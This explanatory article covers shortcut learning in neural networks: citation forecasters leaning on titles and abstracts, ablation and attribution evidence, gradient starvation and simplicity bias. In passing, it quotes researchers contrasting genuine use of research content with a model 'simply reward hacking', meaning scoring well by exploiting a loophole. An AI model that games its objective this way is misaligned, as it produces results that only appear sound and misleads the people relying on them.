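# Shortcut learning from titles, abstracts and other partial inputs in neural networks

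## What is a shortcut inside the input?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to base their predictions on cues that work on familiar data but fail elsewhere. Sometimes the cue is in one small part of the input. For example, a neural network given the full text of a scientific paper may still base its prediction mostly on the abstract. Hull and Bihlo (2025), in *ForeCite*, trained language models to forecast citation rates from full papers and found that titles and abstracts had the most influence on the forecasts, although removing either barely lowered accuracy. Models that grade papers may do the same. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kaneko in which three language models rated full papers more highly after only the abstract was rewritten.

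Whether this is a fault depends partly on the data, partly on the particular model and partly on what people want the model to do. These considerations are easy to confuse.

### Training, features and test sets

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It is trained on examples with known answers, called labels. For each example, the network produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the label. An optimisation procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. After many repetitions, the function fits the examples.

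This procedure doesn't specify how the function should arrive at its answers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of birds. A network trained to separate landbirds from waterbirds receives pictures and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. If most waterbirds in the collection have water behind them, a function that detects water will lower the loss considerably.

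A feature is a property of the input that a model can compute and use, such as water in the background of an image, the shape of a beak, or the presence of a certain word in a title.

Practitioners usually test a network by shuffling their examples, training on most of them and holding back the rest as a test set. Because the split is random, both portions come from the same distribution. A good test score rules out mere memorisation, but the network may still depend on a regularity that runs through the whole collection. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) observes that the usual 80/20 split leaves such a shortcut equally present in both portions. Ruling out this dependence requires out-of-distribution data, which come from different conditions, such as a later year, another hospital or a journal with different conventions.

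### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave "shortcut" its current meaning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. The phenomenon already had several names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was watching the questioner's face.

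Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by elimination. They first set aside rules that fail on the training examples, then rules that fit those examples but fail on new ones of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. Of the rules that remain, shortcuts fail on out-of-distribution data and the intended rule does not. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. It did no better than guessing when the objects were moved to other positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training data marks shape as the right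 answer.

A model that relies on a shortcut can even outscore a more reliable one on an ordinary test. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to predict how likely one search algorithm was to beat another on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the scores they encounter, so stretching the scale of those scores doesn't change their behaviour. The model reached an R² of 0.85 (1 means perfect prediction) on ordinary test problems, but only 0.23 on stretched versions of the same problems, which had the same correct answers. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both sets.

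Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) remark in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that the literature treats "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" as largely synonymous. *Navigating Shortcuts* distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is in the data and links the label to a feature irrelevant to the intended task, from a shortcut, which appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A model can therefore be trained on a dataset full of spurious correlations without learning a shortcut.

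Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly than machine-learning researchers do. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, define the conventional sense as a non-causal relationship that arises from coincidence or confounding, and argue that machine-learning researchers in practice judge a correlation by its effect on a model's behaviour. Formal definitions also differ. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) requires that a spurious attribute not predict the label, whereas *Navigating Shortcuts* holds that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no unified definition in the field and list three approaches, which define a shortcut as a feature that fails under changed conditions, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that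 small adversarial changes to the input can break. For titles and abstracts, failure under changed conditions is the most workable criterion, because researchers can test it without first deciding whether an abstract helps cause a paper's citations, as it very possibly does.

Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the intended task, which someone has to specify. *Navigating Shortcuts* points out that if a naturalist wanted to classify photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Similarly, relying on the abstract may be reasonable for a model that forecasts what busy scientists will cite, if those scientists read little else, but it is a shortcut for a model that judges whether an experiment was sound.

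### Predictive, relied on, necessary

An input x can be split into two parts, x = (p, b). The peripheral part p, such as a title, an abstract, a caption or the border of an image, summarises or accompanies the main content. The body b is everything else. The label is y, and f is a model trained on the whole input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) uses a split of this kind for tasks with paired inputs, such as a passage and a question about it.

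Saying that p predicts the label means that someone who saw only p could guess y better than chance. This is a fact about the data. The usual check is a partial-input baseline, a separate model trained and tested on p alone.

The claim that f relies on p is a separate one. It means that changing p while holding b fixed can change f's prediction. Reliance is a fact about one trained model, and Elazar and colleagues stress that a partial-input baseline cannot establish it, since the baseline is a different model from f.

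A third claim is that the task needs p, or that p is necessary, which means that a model trained on b alone cannot do as well as a model trained on both p and b.

In this invented example, p is predictive and relied on, but unnecessary. A library wants to sort 1,000 medical papers into 500 that report a randomised trial and 500 that do not. The methods section always shows which group a paper belongs to. Titles are less reliable, because the word "randomised" appears in 450 titles from the first group and in 50 from the second, such as "Why we could not run a randomised trial". Suppose a network trained on titles and bodies together learns to classify every paper by whether its title contains "randomised".

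- The title predicts the label, since a rule that uses nothing else gets 900 papers right.
- The network relies on the title, since putting a different title on the same paper can reverse its answer.
- The task does not need the title, since a second network, trained on bodies alone, could get all 1,000 right.

The first network's rule is also a shortcut. At a journal whose house style keeps study design out of titles, the network would label every paper "not randomised". If half the papers were randomised trials, it would mislabel that half, while the second network's accuracy would not drop.

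*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a model's reliance on a variable as its expected loss when that variable comes from an unrelated example, divided by its expected loss on intact data. A value of 1 means no reliance. In the library, random titles would raise the first network's error rate from 10% to 50%, so its reliance on titles is 5. Fisher and colleagues distinguish reliance from "necessity", which analysts measure by fitting one model with the variable and another without it, then comparing their losses. Because this compares two models, it does not measure how much either one relies on the variable. Reliance and necessity can differ because many models may fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different variables.

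Training can produce a model that relies on an imperfect cue even when the same input contains a perfect one. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) constructed an example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each input contained a cue that matched the label 90% of the time, a second feature that always matched it, and 298 columns of random noise. They multiplied the imperfect cue by ten. A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples classified all of them correctly, but scored under 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, on test data in which the cue matched the label only 10% of the time. The model had relied on the cue where it matched the label and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues report the same dependence on the cue in neural networks.

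At least one formal definition of a spurious feature does not cover this result. Tanaka and colleagues count a part of the input as spurious if, during training, it carries information about the label that the core part lacks, and during deployment it carries none. In the data of Puli and colleagues, the perfect feature already determines the label, so the cue adds no information even in training. The cue would not qualify as spurious, even though the model fails by using it. An abstract is often in much the same position, since most of its content also appears in the body. A definition that covers only cues that add information will miss many of the problems abstracts can cause.

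One part of the input can also predict the label without the model relying on that part alone. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence, the premise, supports a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that a model trained on hypotheses alone reached 70% accuracy on a standard dataset, against 91% for a model trained on both sentences. The hypothesis is therefore strongly predictive, but when they edited premises so that the right answer changed, the full-input model mostly changed its answer to match. The task also needs the premise, even though a premise on its own should give almost no clue to the label, because crowdworkers wrote hypotheses for every label to go with each premise.

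Researchers gather evidence on these matters mainly by attribution and ablation. Attribution scores each element of an input for its influence on a prediction. Ablation removes part of the input, at test time or before training, and measures the change in performance. Blanking out the titles when testing the library's first network lowers its accuracy from 90% to 50%, which shows that the network relies on them. Accuracy could instead rise to 100% if the titles were removed before training, which would show that the task doesn't require them.

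Attribution methods can give credit to a feature that the model never used. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index, then scored the features with two versions of a popular method for dividing credit among them. One version gave body mass index no credit. The other gave it some, because it correlates with features that the model did use. Chen and colleagues think both versions are useful, the first for describing the model and the second for describing the data.

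### Two senses of "available"

Abstracts can be more "available" than full papers in two senses. The first is that people can get hold of them more easily. *Affinage* (2026), a system that summarises what the literature reports about individual genes, could retrieve the full text of only about 46% of its target papers, largely because of paywalls. Hull and Bihlo use this sense when they suggest that the influence of titles and abstracts in their model is perhaps to be expected, since researchers can read these parts without paying or downloading anything.

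People's easier access to abstracts does not fully explain the network's behaviour, because the network had the full text. Access could still matter indirectly, since abstracts will predict citations better if scientists cite papers based on their abstracts. That would be a difference in predictivity, though, and Hull and Bihlo had filtered restricted-access papers out of their collection, so paywalls can explain little here.

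In the other sense, "availability" is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. Hermann and colleagues use the word this way and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. When Puli and colleagues multiplied their cue by ten, they made it more available but no more predictive. The two senses can differ. A free abstract may express its main point in a form that is hard for a network to extract, while a paywalled article that is in the training data may have a very easy cue in its reference list.

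## What did the citation-forecasting study find about titles and abstracts?

The evidence that ForeCite depends on titles and abstracts comes from two short analyses in a larger project. Hull and Bihlo mainly wanted to know how well a language model could forecast a paper's citation rate from its text, and how much the forecasts would improve with larger models and more data.

The researchers searched Elsevier's collection for seven biomedical keywords in every month from January 2000 to December 2024. After they removed duplicates, damaged files, non-English papers and outliers, more than 900,000 papers remained. The model predicted the logarithm of a paper's average number of citations per month from its text, including section headings and captions, and from details such as the authors, publication date and journal name.

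A language model converts a text into a list of numbers and normally uses them to predict the next word. Hull and Bihlo fed these numbers into a linear layer, which multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a single forecast. They first trained this layer alone, then fine-tuned the language model along with it.

Because of limited computing power, the researchers used only 16% of the collection, or about 144,000 papers. On test papers, forecasts from their largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, had a Pearson correlation of r = 0.844 with the true values. Pearson correlation is 1 when forecasts and true values lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the papers, was 0.826.

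Hull and Bihlo describe this as 27 points better than the previous best result. But earlier systems worked on other collections of papers, so part of the gap may come from an easier task. For example, a paper from late 2024 had only weeks to gather citations before Hull and Bihlo counted them, so a model could improve its forecasts just by using the publication date.

### High attribution, small losses

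To find out which words influenced the forecasts, Hull and Bihlo computed gradients, which measure how much a forecast would change if the model's representation of one token (a word or part of a word) changed slightly. Title and abstract tokens scored highest on average, and ordinary body text scored very low. Stock phrases such as "In this article we" usually lowered the forecast, while "additionally" and "moreover" often raised it. The names of the most prominent authors had a consistent effect, but other authors' names, journal names and dates did not.

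Hull and Bihlo don't give scores by section or say how many papers they sampled. The one heatmap they publish covers only the abstract of a paper on multiple sclerosis drugs, so readers can't check the contrast with the body. A low average score per token also doesn't mean that the body has little influence overall, because the body is much longer. If each of an abstract's 300 tokens scored 10 and each of a body's 6,000 tokens scored 1, the body's total would be twice the abstract's.

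The second analysis was an ablation of Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model trained on the same share of the collection. The correlation (r) was 0.787 with the full input, 0.782 without titles and 0.777 without abstracts. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in citation rates that the forecasts can account for, which was about 62% for the full input. Removing titles lowered this share by about 0.8 percentage points, and removing abstracts lowered it by about 1.6.

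These losses are small. When Hull and Bihlo halved the same model's training data to 8% of the collection, r also fell to 0.777.

The losses may be partly chance, because each figure comes from a single training run. In *CiMaTe*, Hirako, Sasano and Takeda (2024) trained each of their citation models three times from different random starting points. One model's Spearman correlation had a standard deviation of 0.012 across runs, larger than either of ForeCite's losses. ForeCite's scores may vary less between runs because it had far more training data, but a difference of 0.005 between two single runs is still weak evidence.

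An abstract can receive high attribution even if removing it reduces accuracy only slightly, because papers repeat information across sections. The abstract of a drug trial names the disease, the drug and the main result, and so do the introduction and the conclusion. A model can respond strongly to the abstract when it is present and get much the same information from other sections when it is missing. The gradient also describes how one forecast responds to a slight change in an intact paper, whereas the ablation compares accuracy over a whole test set. Removing abstracts could change many individual forecasts without making them much worse on average.

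### Are they "convenient surrogates"?

Hull and Bihlo conclude that titles and abstracts are "convenient surrogates rather than strictly necessary features". The evidence that they aren't necessary is fairly good for each one separately. But the study reports no test with both removed, and a title and an abstract may each make up for the loss of the other. The phrase "training without titles/abstracts" in the discussion could suggest that both were removed at once, but the appendix only describes removing each separately.

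It is also unclear whether they retrained the model. The discussion mentions training, while the appendix mentions only removing the tokens. If they did retrain it, the ablation tested whether abstracts are necessary for accurate predictions and is little evidence of how much the original model relied on them. If they deleted abstracts only at test time, the small loss suggests that the original model's accuracy didn't depend much on them, despite the high saliency scores.

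"Surrogates" is a stronger claim than "not necessary", because it implies that the abstract was standing in for the research described in the body and that the model could use the body instead. Hull and Bihlo are hopeful about this, suggesting that the small losses may show that such models can use the content of the research rather than "simply reward hacking", meaning scoring well by exploiting a loophole. But a model without the abstract still has the title, introduction, author names and journal name, and it can use all of these without following the research in any depth.

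The journal name is a plausible substitute. In *LLM4Impact*, Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026) built a citation forecaster that uses titles, abstracts and information about authors, references and venues. They changed one kind of information at a time for 20 computer science papers. Changing the venue moved the forecasts most, and changing the authors had much less effect. This shows that a forecaster can depend heavily on where a paper appeared, but the test was small and did not include ForeCite, whose own saliency scores showed no consistent effect of journal names.

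We don't know how much of the body ForeCite used, because each version inherited its maximum input length from its underlying language model, and Hull and Bihlo don't report how much of a typical paper fitted. Knowledge of language did matter, since r fell by at least 0.313 when they reset Llama-3.2-1B to random values before training, erasing everything it had learned from earlier text. This suggests that the forecasts depend on more than simple properties such as length, but it doesn't show which part of the paper supplies the useful language.

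Training one model on bodies alone and another on titles and abstracts alone would help settle the matter. If the second scored close to 0.787, the body would be adding little. Hull and Bihlo report neither model, but other researchers have made similar comparisons on other collections.

### Abstracts against full text in other citation models

Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) provide the closest support for Hull and Bihlo's reading in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*. They trained separate models on different parts of computational linguistics papers, using five random starting points for each. The model trained on titles and abstracts reached a Spearman correlation of 0.498. No single body section did as well: introductions reached 0.452, experiments and results 0.449, conclusions 0.431, and methods 0.399. Adding the rest of the paper to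 the title and abstract brought only marginal gains. Hoepner and colleagues think the title and abstract probably capture most of what a paper's content can reveal about its citations, and that the remaining differences may come from things like the authors' networks.

Hirako and colleagues found the opposite, also in computational linguistics. They forecast citations one year after publication and tested every model on papers newer than its training data. The main text did clearly better than the title and abstract, provided that the model handled it well. These are their Spearman correlations:

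| Input and method | Computational linguistics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| First 512 tokens of the main text | 0.385 | 0.384 |
| First 4,096 tokens of the main text | 0.379 | 0.391 |
| Whole main text, language model not fine-tuned | 0.375 | 0.272 |
| Opening of every section (CiMaTe) | 0.436 | 0.409 |

The method in the fourth row leaves its language model unchanged and trains only the layers on top. It had the most text, yet it barely matched the results from the title and abstract alone in one field and did much worse in the other. Hirako and colleagues suspect that the lack of fine-tuning caused this. Hoepner and colleagues also left their language model unchanged, and for long texts they averaged its output over many chunks. Their small gains from the full paper may therefore reflect the method as much as the content of the papers. They acknowledge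 that their larger models overfitted because they had too little data, and that full-text models might do better with more data.

The body of a paper can thus hold useful information that the abstract lacks, but a model may need fine-tuning and a way to take in the paper's whole structure to benefit from it. ForeCite was fine-tuned and had far more data than either of these projects, so it was better able to use the body, though this doesn't show that it did.

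More recently, Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, forecast citations using only the title, abstract and publication date of papers on the preprint server arXiv. For papers from early 2021, their forecasts had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with citations over the following five years. ForeCite's 0.826 is higher, but this doesn't show that the body text made the difference, because the two projects used different papers and different targets, and Li and Jacobson tested on papers later than their training data.

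Information from outside a paper can also improve citation forecasts. *PreScience* (2026) found that forecasts from titles and abstracts improved when the model also received text from the paper's most influential references and the authors' earlier publications. Adding numbers such as the authors' past citation counts brought smaller gains. A full-text model that outperforms an abstract-only model might be using similar clues from the reference list and author names rather than the paper's argument or evidence.

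### Predicting acceptance

Researchers have also removed sections from models that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. An early example is Yang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Academic Paper Rating Based on Modularized Hierarchical Convolutional Neural Network*. They collected 19,218 artificial intelligence papers and trained a network that processed each part of a paper separately before combining the results. It predicted acceptance with 67.7% accuracy, where guessing would get about 50%. They then removed one part at a time:

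| Part removed | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Author names | 3.1 |
| Conclusion | 2.7 |
| Abstract | 2.2 |
| Introduction | 2.0 |
| Related work | 1.7 |
| Methods | 1.5 |
| Title | 1.1 |

As in ForeCite, the abstract mattered about twice as much as the title, and neither was essential. The methods section mattered less than the abstract, although it is usually much longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that methods vary too much from paper to paper for their network to find a common pattern. They found that every drop in performance was statistically significant, but the ranking is less certain because the results for the abstract and the introduction differ by only two of the 1,000 test papers.

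The largest loss came from author names, which contain no research. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that experienced scholars tend to write better papers. That may be true, but a network that uses names this way would underrate good work by newcomers.

The full text had a clearer advantage when Niu, Xue and Pöpper (2023), in *Unveiling the Sentinels*, predicted acceptance at leading computer security conferences. Their classifier reached 91.0% accuracy with full papers and 83.1% with abstracts alone. The task was easier than real reviewing, though. Conferences don't publish rejected submissions, so Niu and colleagues used preprints that had probably been rejected or never accepted. They warn that some of their classifiers may have learned to recognise leftover formatting or publication details. A full paper contains more of these than an abstract, so part of the eight-point gap may come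 from them rather than from the research.

Even after careful cleaning, a paper's body has properties that a model can use without understanding the text. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) removed author names and formatting clues from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and used equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Their best model, which used images of the pages, was right 68% of the time. A simple statistical model that used only features such as length, number of references and certain kinds of word was right 61% of the time, and length was the strongest sign of acceptance. Konan and colleagues also trained a version of their model on a single shrunken image of all the pages. Accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, although text-recognition tests could recover only about 30% of the words from such images, compared with about 80% from the full-size pages.

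If a model in the ForeCite ablation stays accurate without the abstract, it may be using the research in the body, but it may also be using the paper's length, its vocabulary or the number of studies it cites.

A more direct test is to remove a piece of evidence and see whether the score changes. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) tried this with two smaller text-only models released with PaperScorer. From each of 93 papers, they deleted either the paragraphs reporting one result or a similar amount of background text. Deleting a result did not change the scores detectably more than deleting background. Yang and Wang caution that this does not show that the models ignore results. One author inspected 20 of the result deletions and found that six had left the paper incoherent. The statistics also could not rule out a modest effect of content.

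Using the whole paper isn't always better, even when the aim is to judge its content. In *SC4ANM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the novelty scores that reviewers gave to ICLR papers. The best combination of sections was the introduction, results and discussion, and using the entire text brought no significant benefit. The parts of a paper that a model needs evidently depend on whether it is predicting citations, acceptance or novelty, and an abstract that is nearly sufficient for one may be inadequate for another.

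### The decline on newer papers

Hull and Bihlo also tested how well forecasts hold up over time. They trained a small model, Bloom-560m, on papers published before 2023 and tested it on later ones. They chose it because it was released in 2022, so its pretraining could not have included the test papers. At the start of the test period r was 0.713, close to the 0.721 that the same kind of model had achieved on a random test set. It fell to 0.631 after the first month and gradually to 0.511 by the spring of 2025. The forecasts accounted for about 51% of the variation in citation rates (r²) at the start and about 26% by the end. Each figure covers all the test papers up to that month, so the results don't isolate how well the model did on the newest papers.

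A shortcut would produce this kind of decline, but the study gives no evidence that titles and abstracts caused it. Hull and Bihlo ran the ablations and made the published heatmap with Llama-3.2-1B, and they removed no sections from Bloom-560m's input. To test the explanation, they would have to train a second model on the older papers without titles and abstracts, then see whether its accuracy fell less on the newer ones.

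There are several other possible causes. Citation rates are less reliable for newer papers, which have had little time to gather citations. Li and Jacobson's forecasts matched five-year citation counts better than one-year counts, which they attribute to noise in the early counts. Their model's performance also declined on papers from 2020 to 2023. It stayed stable on computer science papers but got worse on physics and mathematics papers, whose share of arXiv had shrunk, so they attribute the overall decline to a changing mix of fields.

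Cao and colleagues traced much of the deterioration in an early version of their forecaster to how it represented publication years. It had a separate learned value for each year, and the values for the test years had never been trained. They replaced these values with a continuous representation of time, but the final model still made larger errors on papers from 2018 to 2020 than on papers from its training years.

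Accuracy can even drop in models that never trained on the task. Konan and colleagues saw accuracy fall sharply between papers from 2025 and papers from 2026, both in their own models and in general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google that they prompted but did not train. The general-purpose models could not have learned a shortcut from the study's training data. The researchers suspect a change in the papers being tested, and something similar could have happened to the biomedical papers in ForeCite's test.

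## Why do networks prefer features that are easy to extract?

ForeCite's input included the abstract and at least some of the body, and the loss favoured neither. In such cases, the features a network learns to use depend on how training changes its parameters. Most of what researchers know about this comes from small artificial datasets in which they control every feature. The results explain how a network could come to depend on abstracts, but they don't show that this happened in ForeCite.

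### How one feature uses up the gradient

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in proportion to how steeply the loss changes with it. The weight on a feature therefore grows quickly when increasing it lowers the loss steeply.

In an invented example, a classifier has to answer +1 or −1. It multiplies each of two features by a weight and adds the results. The shortcut feature is always three times the right answer, so it is +3 or −3. The core feature, which people want the classifier to use, always equals the right answer. Either feature would be enough by itself. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is cross-entropy, the standard choice for classification. For one example, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is the size of the output, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong.

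With this loss, each step raises a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, multiplied by 1/(1 + e^m). The shortcut's weight therefore grows three times as fast as the core's. It also multiplies a feature that is three times as large, so the shortcut contributes nine times as much to the output. The factor 1/(1 + e^m) shrinks from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 when the margin m reaches 5. By then the shortcut contributes 4.5 of the margin and the core 0.5, and the weights have almost stopped changing. If the two features disagreed on a new example, the classifier would predict the shortcut's label and give the wrong answer a probability of about 98%.

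*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation and found that the most frequent features slow the learning of the rarest. Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), feature i starves feature j if making i stronger in the training data leaves the trained network responding less to j. The paper proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and the same examples carry both, but the proof covers only very wide networks whose output is close to a linear function of their parameters.

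The simplest demonstration by Pezeshki and colleagues uses points on a plane, in two crescent-shaped classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal position, which left its boundary very close to many of the points. Training for longer, switching to another optimiser and adding the usual safeguards against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

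They also describe a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every diagram. A network can reach zero loss on the book by learning to read the arrows, and after that no gradient remains for learning chess. The harm comes from failing to learn chess as well as the arrows, and it appears only when the network is given a board without arrows. If every future board had arrows, starvation could even help by keeping the network from fitting less reliable patterns.

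It is harder to show that starvation explains a failure on more realistic data. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell low digits from high ones on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. It scored 23.7% on test images in which the link between colour and label was reversed, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape could predict its label only 75% of the time, while colour predicted it 80% to 90% of the time in training. Any classifier that made the best use of the training data would have followed colour when the two conflicted. The network did learn a shortcut, but colour's greater predictivity could explain this without starvation.

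Their test on photographs of celebrities is more informative because the label was the intended feature itself, hair color. A network trained to distinguish blond hair from dark hair reached 94.6% accuracy on average but only 40.4% on its worst group. Blond men were the rarest group, with 1,387 of the 162,000 training images, so the network could reach a very low loss while learning little from them.

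### Simple features against complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested features that were equally predictive but differed in complexity. They measured complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the feature allows. A feature is simple if one threshold separates its positive and negative examples, and more complex if they alternate in five bands, which take four thresholds to separate.

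Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on data with one simple feature and many banded ones. Any one of these features was enough to predict every label. They then shuffled a feature's values among the test examples to test whether the predictions depended on it. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the banded features at once had almost no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple one.

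The networks preferred the simple feature even when it was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the simple feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each banded feature could classify them all. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95%, so the preference lowered their accuracy even on ordinary test data.

Shah and colleagues also made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a small CIFAR-10 photograph in the bottom half, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to tell the cars from the trucks. These images are a little like a document whose short, easy part gives the same answer as its longer, harder part.

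It is unclear how complete this indifference has to be. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes the same joined images, treating the top ranks in a network's spectrum as its most important features. By this analysis, networks generally do use the photographs.

Shah and colleagues proved a version of their result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Training on data with d input values, most of them noise, gave the simple feature a weight roughly √d times as large as that of a three-band feature. The three-band feature's weight barely changed from its random starting value.

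### Setting predictivity and availability separately

A feature can be easy to learn because it reliably predicts the label or because it takes up a lot of the input. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation combines these two properties. They built a dataset in which they could set each one separately.

Each example had a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. Each number was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of y × μ and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign usually matched the label, and a larger μ made it match more often. For a predictivity of 0.90, meaning that the sign matches the label 90% of the time, μ must be about 1.28. For 0.85, it must be about 1.04.

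They set each feature's availability by multiplying its hidden number by an amplification factor and spreading the result across 100 input values, along a separate random direction for each feature. Doubling the factor doubles the feature's contribution to the input without changing how often the sign of the hidden number matches the correct label. The network receives only the sum of the two features' contributions.

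The shortcut carries information about the label, so even a statistically optimal classifier would use it to some extent. Hermann and colleagues compared each network with that classifier. With predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 and the correlation they chose between the features, the optimal rule gives the core number about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut number. They tested the networks on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers and scored how much more closely the answers followed the shortcut's sign than the core's. The shortcut bias is a network's score minus the optimal classifier's, so it is zero when the network uses the shortcut exactly as much as the shortcut's predictivity warrants.

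When the shortcut and core features both had a predictivity of 0.90, networks favored the more amplified one. Enough amplification made the shortcut so available that networks preferred it even when it was less predictive than the core feature.

Adding layers to the network also increased the bias when the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplification. In another comparison, Hermann and colleagues kept the data and starting weights the same and changed only the hidden units' activation function. Networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) had a larger bias than linear networks, which had almost none. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias. The researchers also changed availability without amplification, by passing the core feature through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input. Trained networks then preferred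 the shortcut, which had gone through fewer layers.

Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in linear models, yet the invented classifier above is linear and still follows its shortcut, and the linear model of Puli and colleagues relied on an amplified cue. The difference probably lies in the loss. Hermann and colleagues trained on squared error, and the predictions of the best linear solution for squared error do not depend on feature scale, because halving a feature's weight offsets doubling its size. For data like theirs, that solution is also the optimal classifier they used as the yardstick, so a linear network trained to convergence should show almost no bias. Cross-entropy behaves differently when a model can classify every training example correctly. It keeps falling as margins grow, and an amplified feature produces a large margin with a small weight.

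Surprisingly, the nonlinear networks were biased on squared error too. They could have represented the optimal rule but learned a different one.

### Birds, faces and the size of an object

Hermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. They varied each feature's availability by changing how many pixels its shape covered. ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, relied more on the larger shape when both were equally predictive. When the shortcut was four times as available as the core feature, the network relied more on the shortcut even where the shortcut predicted the label less well.

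The same team then used Waterbirds, in which bird type correlates with a land or water background. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, the network did better on test pictures where bird and background agreed and much worse where they conflicted, while the optimal classifier changed far less. On CelebA face photographs, a network trained to predict whether people had labelled a face "attractive" was similarly oversensitive to whether the person was smiling.

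These comparisons suggest that backgrounds and smiles are more available than the intended features, but the evidence is indirect, because availability is inferred from what predictivity doesn't explain. Hermann and colleagues tested this more directly in another Waterbirds experiment. They enlarged the birds, deleted patches of background or turned the background grey, without changing how often the background matched the label. Each change made the network more accurate on birds in front of the wrong background, as did blurring the background or adding noise to it.

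The same pattern appeared in a larger network that had already been trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, and had only its final layer trained on the birds. But the earlier training helped, and it changed how much each alteration of the background mattered.

### What the kernel theory predicts

A training step that changes a network's output on one example usually changes its output on similar examples too. The neural tangent kernel is a function that gives the size of this effect for any pair of inputs. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so mathematicians can use it to predict how training will go.

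The theory breaks the kernel into eigenfunctions. Each one is a pattern of outputs across the data, and its eigenvalue sets how fast the network learns it. With squared error, the remaining error in each pattern shrinks exponentially. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, training removes about 65% of the error in the faster pattern in the time it takes to remove 10% of the error in the slower one. According to the theory, networks learn shortcuts because the shortcuts' patterns have large eigenvalues.

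Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to calculate how sensitive a trained network is to a small change in each feature's amplification. In a linear network, the sensitivities are equal whatever the amplifications. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the sensitivity is greater for the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ.

Of the features described above, the core has a μ of 1.28 and the shortcut 1.04, so the shortcut's product of μ and amplification is larger once its amplification is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times the core's. The theory predicts that the network will be more sensitive to the core below this threshold and to the shortcut, the less predictive feature, above it. If both features are equally predictive, any extra amplification of the shortcut is enough to bias the network towards it.

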